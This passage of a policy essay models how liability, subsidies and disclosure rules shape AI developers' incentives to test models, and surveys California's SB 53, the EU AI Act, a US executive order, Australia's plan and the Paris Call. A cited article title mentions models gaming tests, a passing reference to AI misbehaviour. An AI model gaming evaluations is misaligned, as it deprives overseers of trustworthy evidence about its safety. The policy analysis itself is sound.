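Courts might instead excuse any developer that tested its model. This works well with a perfect test, but it gives developers a reason to prefer a bad one. The earlier test passes 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. With damages of 400, a developer that still has to pay for unsafe models that pass will pay up to about 22 for this test. If taking the test excuses the developer, it will pay up to about 34, and it would pay up to 40 for a test that passed every model. The rule's value therefore depends on which tests qualify.

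Polinsky and Shavell find that voluntary and required disclosure have the same effect if firms must compensate users fully for any harm, however careful the firms were. Users then have no reason to care about the risk, so demand doesn't depend on what firms disclose. If firms are liable only when they are careless, they take enough care to avoid paying, and the earlier arguments about disclosure still apply. The first result requires full compensation, which would be impossible in a disaster that killed many people or bankrupted the developer.

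### When the public pays part of the bill

A subsidy is useful when a developer is willing to pay part of the cost of a test but not all of it. At p = 0.6, for example, a public subsidy of 10 is enough to make the developer buy the test that costs 40, and society gains 20.

The government may not know which developers need the money. If half of the tests cost 10 and half cost 40, a grant of 10 for each test would also go to developers who would have tested anyway, so the government would spend 20 for each additional test. A large subsidy can also lead developers to run tests that aren't worth the cost. If a test costs 70, a subsidy of 40 would lead the developer to run it, and society would lose 10.

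The table shows the highest total cost at which an uninformed developer will buy a perfect test, assuming that no other developer tests voluntarily.

| Rule | Market, p = 0.6 | Approval, p = 0.6 | Approval, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, results may stay secret | 12 | 30 | 0 |
| Required publication | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Required testing | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Liability of 400 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Liability capped at 100 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
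| Subsidy of 10 | 22 | 40 | 10 |

A cap on damages matters much less for the ordinary developer in the market version. Even with damages of 100, it would lose 10 on average by releasing an untested model, so it tests or stays out of the market. The trusted developer still expects to earn 40 from an untested release, so it has little reason to test. Under the subsidy alone, it would accept a test costing 10, but only because the public would pay the full cost.

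### Laws and agreements by December 2026

Real frameworks mix these rules. The table gives the main duties in five of them.

| Framework | Who must test | Who pays | What must be published |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Large developers assess their own models | The developer | A safety framework, and a report on each new model |
| EU AI Act and its voluntary code | Developers of models with systemic risk | Mainly the developer | Under the code, summaries where needed to deal with the risk |
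| US testing framework, voluntary | Nobody | Not specified | Nothing |
| Australia's plan, no bill yet | Developers would have to allow independent evaluation | Not settled | Not settled |
| Paris Call, a political declaration | Nobody, though developers promise to support evaluation | Not specified | Findings that aren't sensitive |

#### California

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, mainly requires publication. According to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, reports that the duty to publish a framework applies to companies with annual revenue above $500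 million.

Large developers have to assess their models, but they design the assessments themselves and don't have to hire an outside tester. They must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, which makes outside testing visible. The signalling models predict that this will discourage optional outside tests unless customers or regulators start to distrust AI models without them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than many of the tests discussed here would cost.

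Still, these companies run many tests for their own purposes, and the law makes some of the results public. It also protects whistleblowers, which makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result by pretending it never ran the test. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for later policy. That evidence will probably be weakest on dangers that developers chose not to investigate.

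#### The European Union

The EU comes closest to required testing. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, try to provoke harmful behaviour and document the results. The EU's AI Office can run its own evaluations or appoint experts to do so. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is therefore €600 million, so paying for a test is much cheaper than refusing.

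Developers that follow the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply are also expected to use independent outside evaluators, unless their model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model, or they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The first exception should save money on minor updates, if the reference model was tested thoroughly. The second could become common while qualified evaluators are scarce.

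Developers give their full results to the AI Office and publish only summaries, so a bad result needn't drive customers away. This reduces the incentive to avoid testing. But because developers run most evaluations themselves, they may still prefer lenient ones. The AI Office's power to repeat a test is the main protection against this.

#### The United States

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed in June, set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. It doesn't require results to be published, and it doesn't specify who pays for testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models'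 hacking powers*, reports that officials finished the framework by its August deadline and that the tests cover cyberattacks.

If government access held up a release for the full 30 days, it would cost the developer in the running example about 8.6. The developer gets no public certificate in return, so taking part adds nothing to its sales. In the models, developers therefore take part mainly if the delay is short, or if they value government goodwill or help in finding flaws. Secrecy also has an advantage here, because a bad result doesn't drive customers away and the government can use it to strengthen computer systems before the AI model spreads.

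Outsiders will find it hard to judge the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that the assessors be federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money.

#### Australia and the Paris Call

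By December 2026, Australia had announced a plan but had no bill. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and quickly notify the government of incidents, and that a new regulator could impose significant penalties. According to Neely's *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026), the government aims to legislate in early 2027.

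If the regulator can keep unevaluated models out of the country, the plan will work like required testing, but a developer will risk losing only what it earns there. Suppose the trusted developer earns 5 of its 50 in one country. If only that country requires the test, and a failure wouldn't affect sales elsewhere, the developer will pay at most 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the test costs 10, it will leave the country instead. If three such countries accepted the same certificate, the developer would pay up to 13.5, so it would take the test.

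International agreements could make this kind of recognition easier. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Paris Call, signed in November, is weaker. In the official text, developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" (Dutch government, 2026, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

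Developers can decide that an evaluation isn't appropriate, so the declaration alone should hardly change what they will pay. The signatories also agree to publish findings that aren't sensitive in a standard format. That could discourage voluntary tests for the same reason as any other publication rule, but it would also help countries that require tests to accept each other's results. The declaration says laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, but it doesn't set any amount. Nine governments and nine companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not.
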